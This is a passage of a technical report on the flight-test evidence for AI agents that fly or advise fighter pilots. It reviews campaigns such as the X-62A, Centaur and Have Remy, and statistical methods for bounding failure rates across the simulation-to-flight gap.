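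The distance matters because Falco had won in 2020 by attacking head-on at close range. If 1,200 miles per hour was the closing speed, the aircraft took little more than half a second to go from 3,000 feet apart, the reach of the simulated cone, to 2,000. An agent that had to keep that distance would have had far less time to take the head-on shots Falco favoured. The Pentagon said the team had developed ways to train and test agents to comply with collision avoidance and combat training rules. The agents of 2023 were therefore solving a different problem from the one in the AlphaDogfight Trials, and the 5–0 score there is weak evidence of how they would do.

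Over the 21 flights, the team made more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software, an average of almost 5,000 per flight, according to Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*. The Air Force rightly presented the figure as a sign of rapid progress. But as evidence of reliability, the flights are short records of many different programs.

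The safety pilots had a switch that disconnected the AI, and they did not use it during the dogfights. This is a good result for such violent manoeuvring, but the Air Force did not publish how often pilots used the switch on the earlier flights. Pilots also use it only when something looks dangerous, so an agent can briefly break a limit or choose a poor manoeuvre without giving them a reason to intervene.

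As of DefenseScoop's April 2024 update, the Pentagon had not told the outlet who won. Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, had said in December 2023 that the AI "wins routinely with the way they structured the test". He had just received a DARPA briefing on crewed and uncrewed combat, and did not make clear whether he meant flights or simulations. He attributed the AI's advantage to reaction time, which is a few tenths of a second for the best pilots and far less for a computer. An assistant that only advises would lose most of this advantage because the pilot would still have to react to its advice.

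Hatch and Kozaitis report in *AF Secretary Kendall experiences VISTA of future flight test at Edwards* that Kendall flew in the front seat of the X-62A on 2 May 2024. The flight was a strong public statement of confidence, but such a demonstration adds almost nothing to a test record.

### Shield AI's account of the dogfights

Shield AI, which sells this kind of software, gives the fullest description of what went wrong in the air. The company set thresholds for starting live tests (over 90 per cent kills in attack, under 10 per cent deaths in defence). It also measured how smoothly its agents handled the controls, how efficiently they used g, and how accurately they aimed. It did not publish their scores from the air.

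In early flights the pilots found that the agent closed on its target too aggressively to get a good gun shot. An attacker that starts 900 metres away and closes at 300 metres a second has about two seconds to aim, fire and correct before it reaches the 1,000-foot separation limit. At 100 metres a second it has about six seconds. The pilots suggested a rule of thumb that ties closing speed to range, and the engineers built it into training. The company says that precision and safety improved immediately in later tests.

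Shield AI cites the episode as an example of how simulation and flight do not match one-to-one, but the simulator's physics may have been only part of the problem. The fix was a constraint taken from pilots' experience, which suggests that the training had not penalised a habit any instructor would have criticised. An agent with that habit could have passed the 90 per cent threshold, which counted simulated kills. The episode shows that flights can expose a badly chosen measure of success as well as a badly modelled aircraft.

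No independent technical paper with Shield AI's figures appears to be public, and independent work on the X-62A addresses other questions. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) contains flight data from 14 test points, but a human supplied the commands that the safety software limited. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025), written by an Air Force test pilot, is more useful for identifying what the flights had left out. Its author judged that, by May 2025, the X-62A had not yet dealt with real sensors, jamming and similar interference, uncooperative opponents, or missions other than air-to-air combat. Later campaigns addressed some of these gaps.

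### Centaur on a Gripen E

The first of them took place in Sweden. Saab (2025) announced that Centaur, an agent made by the German company Helsing, had flown on a Gripen E three times, starting on 28 May 2025. The Gripen E is a production fighter, whereas the X-62A is a one-off research aircraft. Centaur flew long-range combat manoeuvres and told the pilot when to fire.

In the third flight, on 3 June, Centaur faced a real Gripen D with a human pilot. The team varied the starting distance, the speed and the angle between the aircraft, and in some runs cut off the data from command and control to see how the agent coped with less information. An airborne early-warning aircraft supported both sides, and the weapons were simulated, according to TWZ's *Saab’s Gripen Tests AI In Long-Range Air-To-Air Engagements* (2025). Centaur therefore had a live opponent and real sensor data, but the flight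 did not test whether its shots would have hit.

Accounts of these flights disagree on whether Centaur controlled the aircraft, which matters for a combat assistant. Saab says that the Gripen gave control to Centaur. Helsing (2025) agrees and adds that a safety pilot could take back control at any time. But Shephard Media's *Saab and Helsing hail world-first as Gripen E aircraft flies with ‘Centaur’* reports that the first two "flights" took place in a simulator and that in the third a pilot followed the agent's commands. If so, there was only one real flight, and it tested something close to an advisory mode.

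The companies' version deserves more weight because both companies knew the test at first hand and their statements agree. Helsing also says that the flights on both dates took place over the Baltic Sea. But the companies had an interest in describing the more impressive event, and flight data would show which version is correct. In both versions, the agent recommended a shot and left the decision to the pilot. The test is therefore one of the few pieces of public flight evidence that bear directly on an assistant that advises, although Saab did not say how often the pilot agreed with the cue to fire or how often it came at the right time.

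Helsing claims that Centaur can gather decades of virtual experience in 24 hours and already has "human-level capabilities" in controlling aircraft. The first claim describes the amount of practice, but the value of that practice depends on how good the simulator is. Supporting the second would require a comparison between Centaur and human pilots over many engagements, which neither Helsing nor Saab has published. TWZ quotes Marcus Wandt, the Saab test pilot who flew with Centaur, as saying that it was "not a given" that a pilot could beat an AI-supported opponent. He said some pilots still had a chance, but that would "change fast". Saab planned more flights for the rest of 2025 and intended to keep training the agent on the data in the meantime.

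### Have Remy

Have Remy, a student project at the Air Force Test Pilot School, was the campaign most similar to the missile-evasion assistant. It ran at Edwards in the autumn of 2025, but Lockheed Martin did not reveal it until February 2026. Several participants explained in interviews with Aerospace America how the agents went from simulation to the aircraft.

1. Lockheed Martin trained dozens of agents on simplified missile engagements. Engineers varied the simulated physics at random, in the hope that the real aircraft would fall somewhere within the range that the agents had learned to handle.
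2. The agents with the best scores moved on to a more detailed simulation, and the best of those to a high-fidelity one. In the last of these the students sat in a simulator cockpit and watched the manoeuvres that they expected to fly.
3. At least five agents went on to the X-62A for about half a dozen flights. The crew took off by hand, picked an agent and a scenario on a tablet, and pressed "go".
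4. The agent flew until it had escaped the simulated missile, been hit, or exceeded a safety limit. The crew then took over and set up the next run or went home.

Each step to a better simulator removes some of the agents whose scores were undeserved, because an agent that scores well by exploiting an error in a simple simulator may lose that advantage in a better one. The steps would not expose flaws that all the simulators share, and a single threat model could easily be one of them.

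Most of the manoeuvres were familiar, such as rolling upside down and pulling, or weaving from side to side. In the one unfamiliar manoeuvre, an agent banked right and pushed the nose away to turn left, which lifted the crew out of their seats in negative g, and then dived. First Lieutenant James Wang, a flight test engineer who sat in the front seat, called one of his flights "extremely nauseating".

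That push might have been clever flying or the product of a simulator error, and its appearance alone is not enough to tell which. A test team would want to know how much reference data the aircraft model has for negative g, where pilots seldom fly. The manoeuvre also shows how an assistant's two modes differ. In the flying mode the aircraft simply performs it, but in the advisory mode a pilot with a missile seconds away would have to trust the display enough to bank in the wrong direction and push.

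Lockheed Martin's *Flying Tactical AI From Classroom to Cockpit* (2026) reports that more than 100 test points demonstrated "robust sim-to-real transfer", meaning that what the agents had learned in simulation worked in the air. Participants agreed that the method had worked. The test points were spread over at least five agents, or about 20 each on average. Even if an agent completed 20 independent points without a failure, its true failure rate could be as high as 14 per cent. The Aviationist noted that it is unclear whether the team flew all the tests in one sequence or retrained the agents in the simulator between flights. If it retrained them, some of the test points counted for a single agent would have to be divided between versions of that agent.

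Nobody has published how often the missile hit. Participants stressed that survival was not the aim of the test and that in some scenarios no manoeuvre could have saved the aircraft. The hit rate alone would indeed be misleading. If 20 of 100 scenarios were unsurvivable and the agents escaped in 70, they would have survived 70 per cent of all scenarios but 88 per cent of the survivable ones. A certification authority would need both figures, and would need to know who decided which scenarios were unsurvivable, and when.

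Lockheed Martin had the students try out software that monitored how closely each agent reproduced its simulated performance in flight. This is the most promising part of the project for certification, because the software was meant to measure what earlier campaigns only described, but the company published no results from it. The company reported that its engineers could recreate in simulation what an agent had done in the air, which helps them find faults. Certification credit, however, depends on predicting a flight, which is harder than recreating it afterwards, when engineers can adjust the simulation until it fits.

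Defense Daily's *USAF Test Pilot School And Lockheed Martin Collaborate On Automatic SAM Avoidance* compares automatic missile avoidance with the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, which the Air Force fielded in 2014 to save pilots who are about to hit the ground. The comparison fits the way the X-62A responded, since a Lockheed executive said the pilot "didn't have to do anything". It is less useful for judging how hard the evidence will be to collect. The ground system has one recovery, rolling upright and pulling up, which engineers can examine in detail, while a missile-evasion agent chooses among a great many manoeuvres, some of which surprise fighter pilots.

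### Have Heat

DefenseScoop's *Air Force expands autonomous flight tests with live, AI-enabled intercepts* reports that tests on the X-62A relied heavily on simulated sensor inputs until 2026. That April, a campaign called Have Heat gave an agent data from a real infrared sensor, Lockheed Martin's Legion Pod. The sensor tracked a live T-38 jet trainer, and the agent used the track to steer the X-62A into position for an intercept. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) reports 27 such intercepts in eight flights.

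This closed one of the largest gaps between the AlphaDogfight Trials and real flight. An infrared sensor gives a good bearing on a target but only an indirect estimate of its distance, and the track can cut in and out or disappear. Simulations with perfect information could not show that an agent can cope with this. The result matters for both modes of an assistant, because bad data would spoil advice as well as manoeuvres. It does not extend to missile warnings, which come from different sensors and leave much less time to respond.

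Lockheed Martin reported 27 successful intercepts but not how many the agent attempted. Succeeding in all 27 attempts would be a good record, but the success rate would be only 68 per cent if the agent had made 40. The company also did not define a successful intercept or say whether the T-38 tried to escape. A target that flies a steady course is a reasonable place to start, but it is very different from an opponent who knows that the X-62A is there.

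A second campaign that month, Have Holidays, put an agent from another supplier on the X-62A, along with new rules to keep an autonomous aircraft inside limits set by its operators. Kohler's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* lists what the team integrated and evaluated but gives no results for the agent. The Air Force plans to add a radar and more computing power next, which would let it test agents on several real sensors at once.

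### What the campaigns published

| Campaign | Opponent or threat | Published | Missing from the public accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-62A, December 2022 | Simulated aircraft | 12 flights, over 17 hours | What differed from simulation, and by how much |
| X-62A, September 2023 | Live F-16 | Closest distance, no use of the disconnect in dogfights | Number of dogfights, who won, limits broken |
| Centaur, May–June 2025 | Live Gripen D | Three flights (disputed), conditions varied | Number of engagements, outcomes |
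| Have Remy, autumn 2025 | Simulated missiles | Over 100 test points, at least five agents | Hits, runs ended by a safety limit, size of mismatch |
| Have Heat, April 2026 | Live T-38 | 27 intercepts in eight flights | Attempts, failures, definition of success |

Most of the published figures count activity. They establish that agents trained in simulation can control a fighter through hard manoeuvres, which was in doubt before 2022. An outsider cannot use them to calculate a success rate for any of the five campaigns, or to tell how well simulation predicted any single result.

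There are legitimate reasons not to publish more. The infrared data in Have Heat were classified, and a table of which missiles an agent can escape would help missile designers. An airworthiness authority could see much of what the public cannot, so it may have evidence that is missing from the table here. But nearly everything public comes from the organisations that built or flew the agents, and they chose what to release. An applicant who cited these campaigns in support of a new assistant would have to obtain the underlying records, including those of failed runs.

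### Permission to test and type certification

None of these flights required anyone to certify an agent for service. A test permission allows particular crews to fly a particular aircraft, within set limits, to learn something. Type certification is a judgement that a design meets its airworthiness requirements, and it lets ordinary crews fly every aircraft built to that design. Before a test flight, the authority asks whether the crew will be safe even if the agent misbehaves, but before certification it has to ask how often the agent will misbehave.

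On the X-62A, the answer to the first question rests mainly on safeguards outside the agent. Kohler writes that machine learning had been "historically prohibited" in flight-critical systems because the risk was high and there was no independent control. Safety pilots who could disconnect the AI provided that control. The aircraft also has an automatic safety trip, which an official at the Air Force Research Laboratory considered the key to rapid testing. With it, the team could fly an agent, retrain it on the results and fly the new version within hours, "without encountering airworthiness or safety issues".

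This arrangement is excellent for research, but it limits what the flights can prove. The Air Force could let a freshly retrained agent fly because it relied on the safety pilot, the trip system and the limits on height and distance, and did not have to trust the agent very much. An applicant therefore could not use the Air Force's permission to show that the agent is safe.

Some of the test safeguards would be missing in squadron service. During a run at Edwards, the safety pilot's only job is to watch the agent with a hand near the controls. A pilot in combat has to watch the enemy, talk to a wingman and manage weapons as well. Test crews also choose when and where each engagement happens, usually thousands of feet above the ground, which a pilot under attack cannot do. The automatic trip could be kept, at least in part, but the applicant would then have to certify it along with the assistant.

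The Swedish flights came closer to service conditions. The Gripen E has a single seat, so the pilot responsible for taking back control was alone in the aircraft. Saab also stresses that the aircraft can fly with the agent outside military test ranges, and Army Recognition's *Saab tests AI-controlled Gripen E fighter jet against human pilot* says the flights took place in civil airspace. This suggests the Swedish authorities had considerable confidence in the aircraft and the pilot's means of taking back control. It does not mean they had certified Centaur, and neither company claims they had. The Swedish procurement agency paid for the project, but funding a test does not amount to approving a design, and the companies do not name the body that cleared the flights.

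A Lockheed Martin executive calls the X-62A research aircraft crucial to efforts "to establish AI certification standards", which suggests that such standards do not yet exist. The Pentagon likewise described the dogfight team as working "in advance of formal verification methods". An applicant can still use flights made under a test permission as evidence for certification, as manufacturers do with any new aircraft. To make that possible, the team must have recorded which version of the agent flew, what the simulator had predicted for each run and how every run ended, including those that the safety pilot or the trip system cut short.

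## How much evidence survives the gap between simulation and flight?

The sim-to-real gap is the difference between an agent's behaviour or results in simulation and in flight. An applicant who has kept the simulator's prediction for every flight can measure it. The larger the gap, the less even a million simulated engagements can show about flight. The public accounts of the fighter campaigns don't report the size of this gap, so the most useful figures come from a small drone and from a comparison between simulated fighters.

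### Where the gap comes from

In *Autonomous fixed-wing interception using reinforcement learning* (2026), van Hamersveld, Smeur and Kriachko describe a 2.9-kilogram aircraft that uses a camera in its nose to chase other drones. They trained its agent in simulation and then flew it in the Netherlands. Their work includes an example of each main source of the gap between simulation and flight.

**Flight dynamics.** The team flew three times to collect data for its aerodynamic model. On a scale where 1 is a perfect fit, none of the modelled forces and moments scored above 0.8, and drag scored 0.57. To compensate, the team varied the simulated aircraft's properties by up to 30 per cent during training.

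**Delay and data rate.** The agent had trained on 40 to 50 updates a second, but in earlier flights the aircraft's computer supplied only 10 to 20. The team counted matching the two rates among its key insights. A fighter flying at 280 metres a second travels 28 metres between updates at 10 updates a second, and less than 6 metres at 50.

**Sensors.** The simulated camera sometimes lost its target, as the real one did, and the agent handled this well. In one real flight, the agent lost its target for at least 1.7 seconds and still intercepted it. But the simulated camera never reported a target that wasn't there. In another real flight, the detector locked on to something else, perhaps a bird, and the agent chased it.

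In training, targets flew at up to 12 metres a second along each axis. When the team simulated targets at 20 metres a second, the agent caught 70.2 per cent of them, while a simple rule that always points the aircraft at the target caught 91.8 per cent. The test shows how much an unfamiliar opponent can affect performance, but it was entirely simulated, so a real opponent might have a larger or smaller effect.

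The agent controlled the aircraft directly, so the dynamics and data-rate problems apply mainly when a combat assistant is flying the aircraft, whereas a false target would also make its advice wrong.

The drone passed through a stationary virtual target, which software had drawn into the camera image, in five of six attempts. It came within three metres of a moving virtual target in four of eight attempts. Against a real drone whose operator was trying to evade, the team counted three successes in six attempts. Pilots broke off the three successful attempts to avoid a collision, and still images show the pursuing drone about 3, 6 and 8 metres from its target, although it may have come closer. In simulation, the team counted only approaches within three metres as successes. Because the team scored simulation and flight differently, an authority could not use these results to calculate how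 often the two disagreed.

After the flights, the team found an error in the training simulator that had made turning about twice as hard as it should have been. Van Hamersveld and colleagues reasonably take the agent's success despite this as a sign of robustness. But it also shows that pass-or-fail flight results can miss a gross error in the physics, since 20 attempts had not revealed this one. Comparing simulated and measured turn rates would probably have exposed it.

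### The same agent in a different aircraft

Sun and Tan (*BVR Sim*, 2026) tested how well an agent's tactics carry over from one aircraft to another. Their agent, trained only on a simulated F-16, chooses changes in heading, height and speed and decides when to fire. A conventional flight controller turns those changes into movements of the control surfaces and throttle. The agent then fought 960 long-range engagements in each of five simulated aircraft, once with a controller adjusted for that aircraft and once with the F-16's settings.

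| Aircraft | Wins with its own controller settings | Wins with the F-16's settings |
|---|---|---|
| F-16 | 52.8% | 53.1% |
| F-15 | 47.4% | 24.9% |
| F/A-18 | 22.0% | 1.9% |
| F-22 | 80.1% | 0.0% |
| F-4N | 32.5% | 26.0% |
| Mean | 47.0% | 21.2% |

Both columns show the same agent. In the F-22 it went from winning four engagements in five to winning none, because the software beneath it responded differently. Training on all five aircraft raised the mean to 55.3 per cent with the right settings, but the mean was still only 29.4 per cent with the F-16's settings, so varied training did not make up for a badly matched controller.

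This comparison was between simulations, so it does not measure the gap to a real aircraft. Only the totals survive from the original experiment, and Sun and Tan say their environment is for research and is not certification-grade. The result is still relevant to an assistant's advisory mode, where a pilot takes the place of the flight controller, because an agent that chooses a heading, height and speed is doing something close to giving advice. If developers train the agent with a simulated controller that obeys every command immediately, its advice may suit a real pilot poorly.

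### Adding the gap to the simulated failure rate

Suppose a test team flies an engagement and also runs it in the simulator, with the same version of the agent, the same starting conditions and the same threat. The discrepancy rate is the share of such matched scenarios in which simulation and flight give different outcomes. Whenever the flight fails, either the simulation fails too or the two outcomes differ. It follows that

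P(flight fails) ≤ P(simulation fails) + P(outcomes differ)

so the real failure rate is at most the simulated failure rate plus the discrepancy rate. The inequality assumes nothing about the physics. It requires only that all three probabilities refer to the same mix of engagements, which should follow the operational profile (how often crews expect to meet each kind of situation).

Suppose now that the missile-evasion agent breaks its height floor 10 times in a million simulated engagements. With 95 per cent confidence, its simulated failure rate is below about 1.7 in 100,000. The team also flies 100 matched engagements, and simulation and flight agree every time. By the same calculation as the zero-failure bound, the discrepancy rate could be as high as 2.951 per cent. Adding the two bounds gives an upper limit of 2.953 per cent on the failure rate in flight. Without any simulation, 100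 flights without a breach would have given a limit of 2.951 per cent.

The simulation makes the result slightly worse, because each of the two limits has a 5 per cent chance of being wrong and their sum therefore carries only 90 per cent confidence. To have 95 per cent confidence in the total, the team must calculate each limit at 97.5 per cent, which raises the sum to about 3.6 per cent. Ten million more simulated engagements would reduce a term that is already negligible without changing the discrepancy rate.

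The inequality is more useful when failures are common. If the agent fails in 20 per cent of a million simulated engagements and 100 matched flights all agree with the simulator, the real failure rate is at most about 23 per cent. With 20 failures in the 100 flights and no simulation, the upper limit would be about 28 per cent.

A team that ignores harmless disagreements, in which the simulation fails and the flight succeeds, must still show that flights rarely fail after the simulator has predicted success. For a good agent in a good simulator, these failures are about as rare as flight failures overall, so showing that they are rare enough would take about as many flights as testing the overall failure rate directly.

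An applicant could also assume a small gap instead of measuring it. *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Certificates* (Chen and Weng, 2026) describes an earlier method by Vincent and others that does this, and points out that its results are valid only if the assumed gap is correct. If an applicant assumes a discrepancy rate of one in 100,000, the total will look excellent, but the authority will have to ask for evidence supporting that rate.

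The simulated rate can be doubtful too. *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* (2026), an audit of simulated robot tests, examined runs in which the simulator had wrongly thrown objects apart on contact. If each of those runs could have either succeeded or failed under correct physics, one agent's success rate on five tasks could have been between 75.8 and 98.5 per cent. Running a million simulations reduces random error but not error caused by faulty physics.

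### Comparing margins instead of passes

A flight that clears the height floor by five metres and one that clears it by 500 both count as passes, so recording the margin keeps information that a pass-or-fail result loses. With pass-or-fail results, telling a 60 per cent success rate from a 70 per cent one takes about 356 independent trials of each agent, according to *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robotics. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a survey of research on robot hands, reports that a test that uses graded scores and stops once the result is clear can need a fraction of the planned trials.

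Suppose that in the 100 matched flights the aircraft's lowest point averages 20 metres below the simulator's prediction, and that the differences have a standard deviation of 15 metres. The team then knows the average error to within about three metres either way and can correct for it. The pass-or-fail record of the same flights would show only that the simulator and the aircraft agreed all 100 times.

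If every simulated dive clears the floor by at least 200 metres, a flight breaks the floor only when the error is 180 metres worse than average, which is 12 standard deviations. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the chance of this is about 2 in 10³³. But Cantelli's inequality, which holds for any distribution with that average and spread, only limits the chance to at most 1 in 145, or 0.7 per cent. The flights can't show which figure is closer, because none of them had an error near that size. An error of 180 metres would probably have a different cause from the ordinary ones, such as a frozen height reading, so the spread of the ordinary errors is little help in estimating how often it occurs.

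Margins are therefore very good for correcting a simulator's typical errors, and they improve on the 3 per cent limit. They support claims of extremely small probabilities only if the applicant can justify the shape of the distribution far beyond the data.

### Letting simulations correct a small sample of flights

With only 100 flights, a team may happen to draw engagements that are easier or harder than average. Simulation can help correct for this by providing a control variate, a second quantity that varies with the one being measured and whose average is already known. Here the measured quantity is the miss distance in flight, and the control variate is the simulated miss distance in the same engagement.

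Suppose the missile misses by 64 metres on average in the 100 flights. In simulations of the same 100 engagements it misses by 70 metres, but over a million simulated engagements the average is only 66. The flown engagements were evidently a little easy, by about four metres in simulation. The corrected estimate is

F̄ − β(Ḡ − θ)

where F̄ is the average in flight, Ḡ is the simulated average for the same engagements and θ is the simulated average over all engagements. The factor β reflects how strongly the flight results follow the simulated ones. With β = 0.9 the estimate is 64 − 0.9 × 4, or 60.4 metres. If the simulator overstates every miss by the same amount, the error appears in both Ḡ and θ and cancels out.

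The benefit depends on the correlation ρ between flight and simulation, which is 1 when one result determines the other exactly along a straight line and 0 when they have no linear relationship. With the best choice of β and a well-known θ, the variance of the estimate (the square of its standard error) is

(1 − ρ²) Var(F) / n

where n is the number of flights. Without the simulations it would be Var(F)/n, so a correlation of 0.9 cuts the variance to 19 per cent. Since variance falls in proportion to the number of flights, 100 flights then do the work of 100/0.19, or about 526.

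| Correlation | Variance left | 100 flights do the work of |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 75% | 133 |
| 0.7 | 51% | 196 |
| 0.9 | 19% | 526 |
| 0.99 | 2% | about 5,000 |

*Sim2Val* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) shows that when the team has run only k extra simulations, the term ρ² in the formula is multiplied by k/(k + n). With 100 flights, 900 extra simulations and a correlation of 0.9, the variance falls only to 27 per cent of its value from flights alone, making the estimate as precise as one from 369 flights without simulation.

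A test of the method on self-driving cars used a simulator that reconstructs scenes from recorded drives. The correlation between simulated and real closest distances to another vehicle at intersections was 0.995, and 138 paired drives plus 781 extra simulations gave the same precision as 807 real drives. On a four-legged robot, the correlation between simulated and real speed errors was only 0.07, and 400 extra simulations reduced the variance by less than half a per cent. The correlation for a fighter's simulator could fall anywhere between these two and may differ from one measurement to another, so the team has to measure it for each claim.

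### What robot tests have saved

Robotics teams are as short of real trials as fighter test teams. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) puts the usual number of real trials at 10 to 60 for robots that handle objects. Several groups have therefore worked on getting reliable results from imperfect simulators.

Prediction-powered inference averages many predictions and corrects the result with a small set of real results. In the missile example, the simulated average is 66 metres and the flights average six metres below their own simulations, so the estimate is 60 metres. This is the control-variate formula with β fixed at 1. If flight and simulated results have the same spread and correlation ρ, the variance of the estimate is 2(1 − ρ) times that of the flights alone. A correlation of 0.9 leaves 20 per cent of the variance, almost as good as the best control variate, but a correlation below 0.5 makes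 the estimate less precise than using the flights alone.

*Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to a robot arm that picks up and moves toy kitchen items. Each comparison used 60 paired trials and hundreds of extra simulations, with partial scores for partial success. The simulations reduced the number of real trials needed by over 25 per cent when the correlation between simulated and real results was 0.72, by over 20 per cent when it was 0.59, and not at all when it was −0.05.

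These savings are useful but much smaller than the roughly 50% that the 1 − ρ² formula gives for ρ = 0.72. Part of the difference is probably because Badithela and colleagues calculate confidence intervals that hold even for small samples, and this stronger guarantee reduces the savings. They warn that control-variate intervals may contain the true value less often than stated, since the team has to estimate the variance from the same few trials. An authority asked to rely on a stated confidence level should want the stronger guarantee.

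The team increased the number of extra simulations to 50,000, but its main method stopped improving after about 5,000. Beyond that, the uncertainty came from the differences between the 60 real trials and their simulations.

Chen and Weng instead use simulators to guide a series of imaginary bets. For every possible value of the true average, a gambler starts with one unit of money and bets against that value before each real trial. The simulators' predictions guide the size and direction of the bets, and simulators that predict well are given more weight. Only the real result decides whether a bet pays. Once the gambler has turned one unit into 20, the team can rule that value out with 95 per cent confidence. A bad simulator leaves a wider range of possible values, but it can't make the confidence level false.

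In their experiments, the method's intervals were about 52 per cent narrower than those of other methods on average, and about 32 per cent narrower with 30 trials or fewer. The method also lets a team check the results after every trial and stop at any point. This would suit flight testing, where bad weather or a broken aircraft may end the campaign early.

### What the flights have to look like

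These methods work only if the team draws its real trials at random from the situations the claim covers. Flight-test teams seldom do this, since they choose informative engagements and avoid dangerous ones. Luo and colleagues acknowledge the same problem in driving data, which tend to over-represent interesting cases.

The pairs must also come from one version of the agent, because retraining can change the correlation. Monitoring software like the kind tried in Have Remy could collect new pairs on every flight. To test the advisory mode, a pilot has to follow the advice in flight, and the simulation needs either a pilot or a tested model of one.

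Missile evasion poses a further difficulty because the flights and the simulations usually share one threat model. If the missile in that model turns too slowly, it will miss by too much in both the flight and the matching simulation. The correlation may be excellent and the discrepancy rate zero despite this error, because the comparison tests the aircraft and the agent but not the missile.

### Why rare failures stay out of reach

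Even if 100 flights gave as much evidence as 526, and none failed, the upper limit on the failure rate would fall only from 3 per cent to about 0.6 per cent. Supporting a rate of one in 100,000 takes about 300,000 trials without a failure. For 100 flights to provide that much evidence, the correlation between simulated and flight results would have to be about 0.9998, and the team would have to prove it. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* estimates that even telling two correlations apart takes several hundred pairs.

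The figure of 526 also applies to an average, such as the mean miss distance. An agent can have an excellent average and still fly into the ground once in 10,000 engagements. Luo and colleagues say that their method estimates averages, and they leave extending it to rare, severe outcomes for future work.

If flights are scored only as pass or fail and all 100 pass, the flight results do not vary, so they cannot be correlated with the simulated results. The robot-arm tests came close to this. The correlation of 0.59 came from trials with four starting positions, one of them hard. Without the hard one, the robot succeeded more consistently and the correlation fell to −0.05. A combat agent that is nearly ready for service should succeed almost everywhere, so as it improves, its flights provide less evidence about whether the simulator predicts its failures.

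The betting method has the same limit. For a possible failure rate μ, the rules allow the gambler's money to grow by a factor of at most 1/(1 − μ) after each clean flight, however good the simulators are. After n clean flights it has grown by a factor of at most 1/(1 − μ)ⁿ, which reaches the 20 needed to rule out μ only when μ is at or above the zero-failure bound. With 100 clean flights and a perfect simulator, the best possible bets rule out only failure rates above about 3 per cent.

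## Can simulation find and count failures that flight tests would never meet?

A fault that appears once in 100,000 engagements will almost certainly not appear in 100 flights, but a test team with enough computers can simulate 100,000 engagements in a day. The team can use these simulations to find failures or to estimate how often they occur, and a method that suits one purpose may be useless for the other. If a search program finds an engagement in which the missile-evasion agent dives through its height floor, the engineers can study the fault, but they do not know whether crews would meet it once in a thousand engagements or once in a billion. To estimate the rate, the team must simulate engagements in the proportions that crews will meet, or correct the estimate for any difference. Even a perfect estimate describes only the simulator, and the discrepancy rate limits what it implies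 about flight.

### Rare demands and quick tests

The exception that Butler and Finelli made for rarely used, quickly tested systems follows from their formula for the expected test time before the first failure, which is approximately

D = RKt / P

where R is the time needed to test one input, K is how often the system receives an input, t is the length of a mission and P is the permitted probability of failure per mission. The test time is proportional to K. With their most demanding target and tests that last a tenth of a second, a system that receives one input an hour would need 32 years of testing, compared with 16 days for one input a month.

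Butler and Finelli did not expect speeding up tests to help much. Testers cannot choose how often a system receives inputs, systems that receive inputs less often usually take longer to process each one, and checking an answer can take longer than producing it.

An assistant that acts once per engagement still comes close to qualifying. If pilots met one missile every 100 flying hours, the British benchmark of 10⁻⁸ per flying hour would become 10⁻⁶ per engagement, and three million simulated engagements without a failure would support that rate with 95 per cent confidence. At 50 seconds per engagement, one computer would need almost five years, but 1,000 computers would finish in less than two days. A program can check the height floor automatically. The agent makes many decisions during an engagement, but the team can count the whole engagement as one input as long as nothing carries over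 to the next.

The exception does not cover the risk that the assistant takes the controls unasked, so the team has to test for that by simulating ordinary flying hours in bulk. Nutaro and Ozmen (2019), in *Using Simulation to Quantify the Reliability of Control Software*, ran a building's air-conditioning software on an emulated computer connected to a model of the building, and simulated 30 days in 1.25 days. They then worked out how quickly 10,000 copies, each running ten times faster than real time, could reveal failures. If the probability of failure were 10⁻⁷ per ten-hour mission, which is about the British benchmark, one failure would be expected to take 42 days to appear. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that the probability is no higher than that would take three times as long, with no failures in that time.

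The emulator can skip periods when the software has nothing to do, but an agent that processes sensor data continuously has few such periods. At real-time speed, the 42 days would become nearly 14 months. Nutaro and Ozmen's approach also depends on a sufficiently faithful model of the surroundings, which is much easier to build for an office than for a battle.

### The cost of plain random simulation

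A clean record provides only an upper limit. To estimate the rate itself, for instance to compare two versions of an agent, the team needs failures to count. In plain Monte Carlo simulation it draws engagements at random from the operational profile, runs them and divides the failures by the runs. If the true failure probability is p, the relative error of the estimate after n runs is about

1 / √(np)

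The expected number of failures is np, so estimating p with an error of 10 per cent requires about 100 failures. If the failure probability is 10⁻⁷, that takes about 10⁹ runs. At 50 seconds each, the runs would take one computer about 1,600 years, or 10,000 computers about two months. The team would have to repeat them after retraining the agent. Katz, Moss and colleagues (2025) note in *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* that reliably estimating a probability of 10⁻⁹ takes billions of simulations.

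### Importance sampling

With importance sampling, the team deliberately makes failures common and then corrects the count. Suppose the agent breaks its floor only when its height sensor reads too high by more than 5.2 standard deviations. If the sensor's errors follow a normal distribution, this happens about once in ten million engagements. The team can instead draw the errors from a distribution centred on 5.2 standard deviations, so that half of the runs fail. It then gives each failure a weight

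w(x) = p(x) / q(x)

where x is the sensor error, p(x) is its probability density in service and q(x) is its density in the biased simulation. An error of exactly 5.2 standard deviations gets a weight of about 1.3 in a million. The team adds up the weights of the failures and divides by the total number of runs, including those that did not fail. The result is an unbiased estimate of the real failure rate, and in this example about 600 runs bring the error down to 10 per cent.

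That saving depends on knowing where the failures are. Suppose the agent also fails when the sensor reads 5.2 standard deviations too low, because it pulls up so hard that the aircraft stalls and falls through the floor. The biased simulation would practically never produce such a reading. The team would report half the true rate, and because the calculated error would still be about 10 per cent, they could not tell from the results that they had missed anything.

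Katz and colleagues acknowledge that a suitable distribution can be hard to choose. They point to the cross-entropy method, in which the team adjusts the distribution over several rounds, typically by moving it towards the runs that came closest to failure. The method works well when all the failures are of one kind. If there are several kinds, the distribution may converge on whichever appeared first, so a careful team also keeps some runs from the original distribution.

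### Subset simulation

Subset simulation needs less advance knowledge because it approaches the failure in stages. *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (2025) describes it as breaking a rare event into a nested sequence of more frequent ones. For the height floor, it would work like this:

1. The team runs a batch of random engagements and records how far above the floor each one bottomed out.
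2. It finds the height that separates the lowest tenth from the rest, say 600 metres above the floor.
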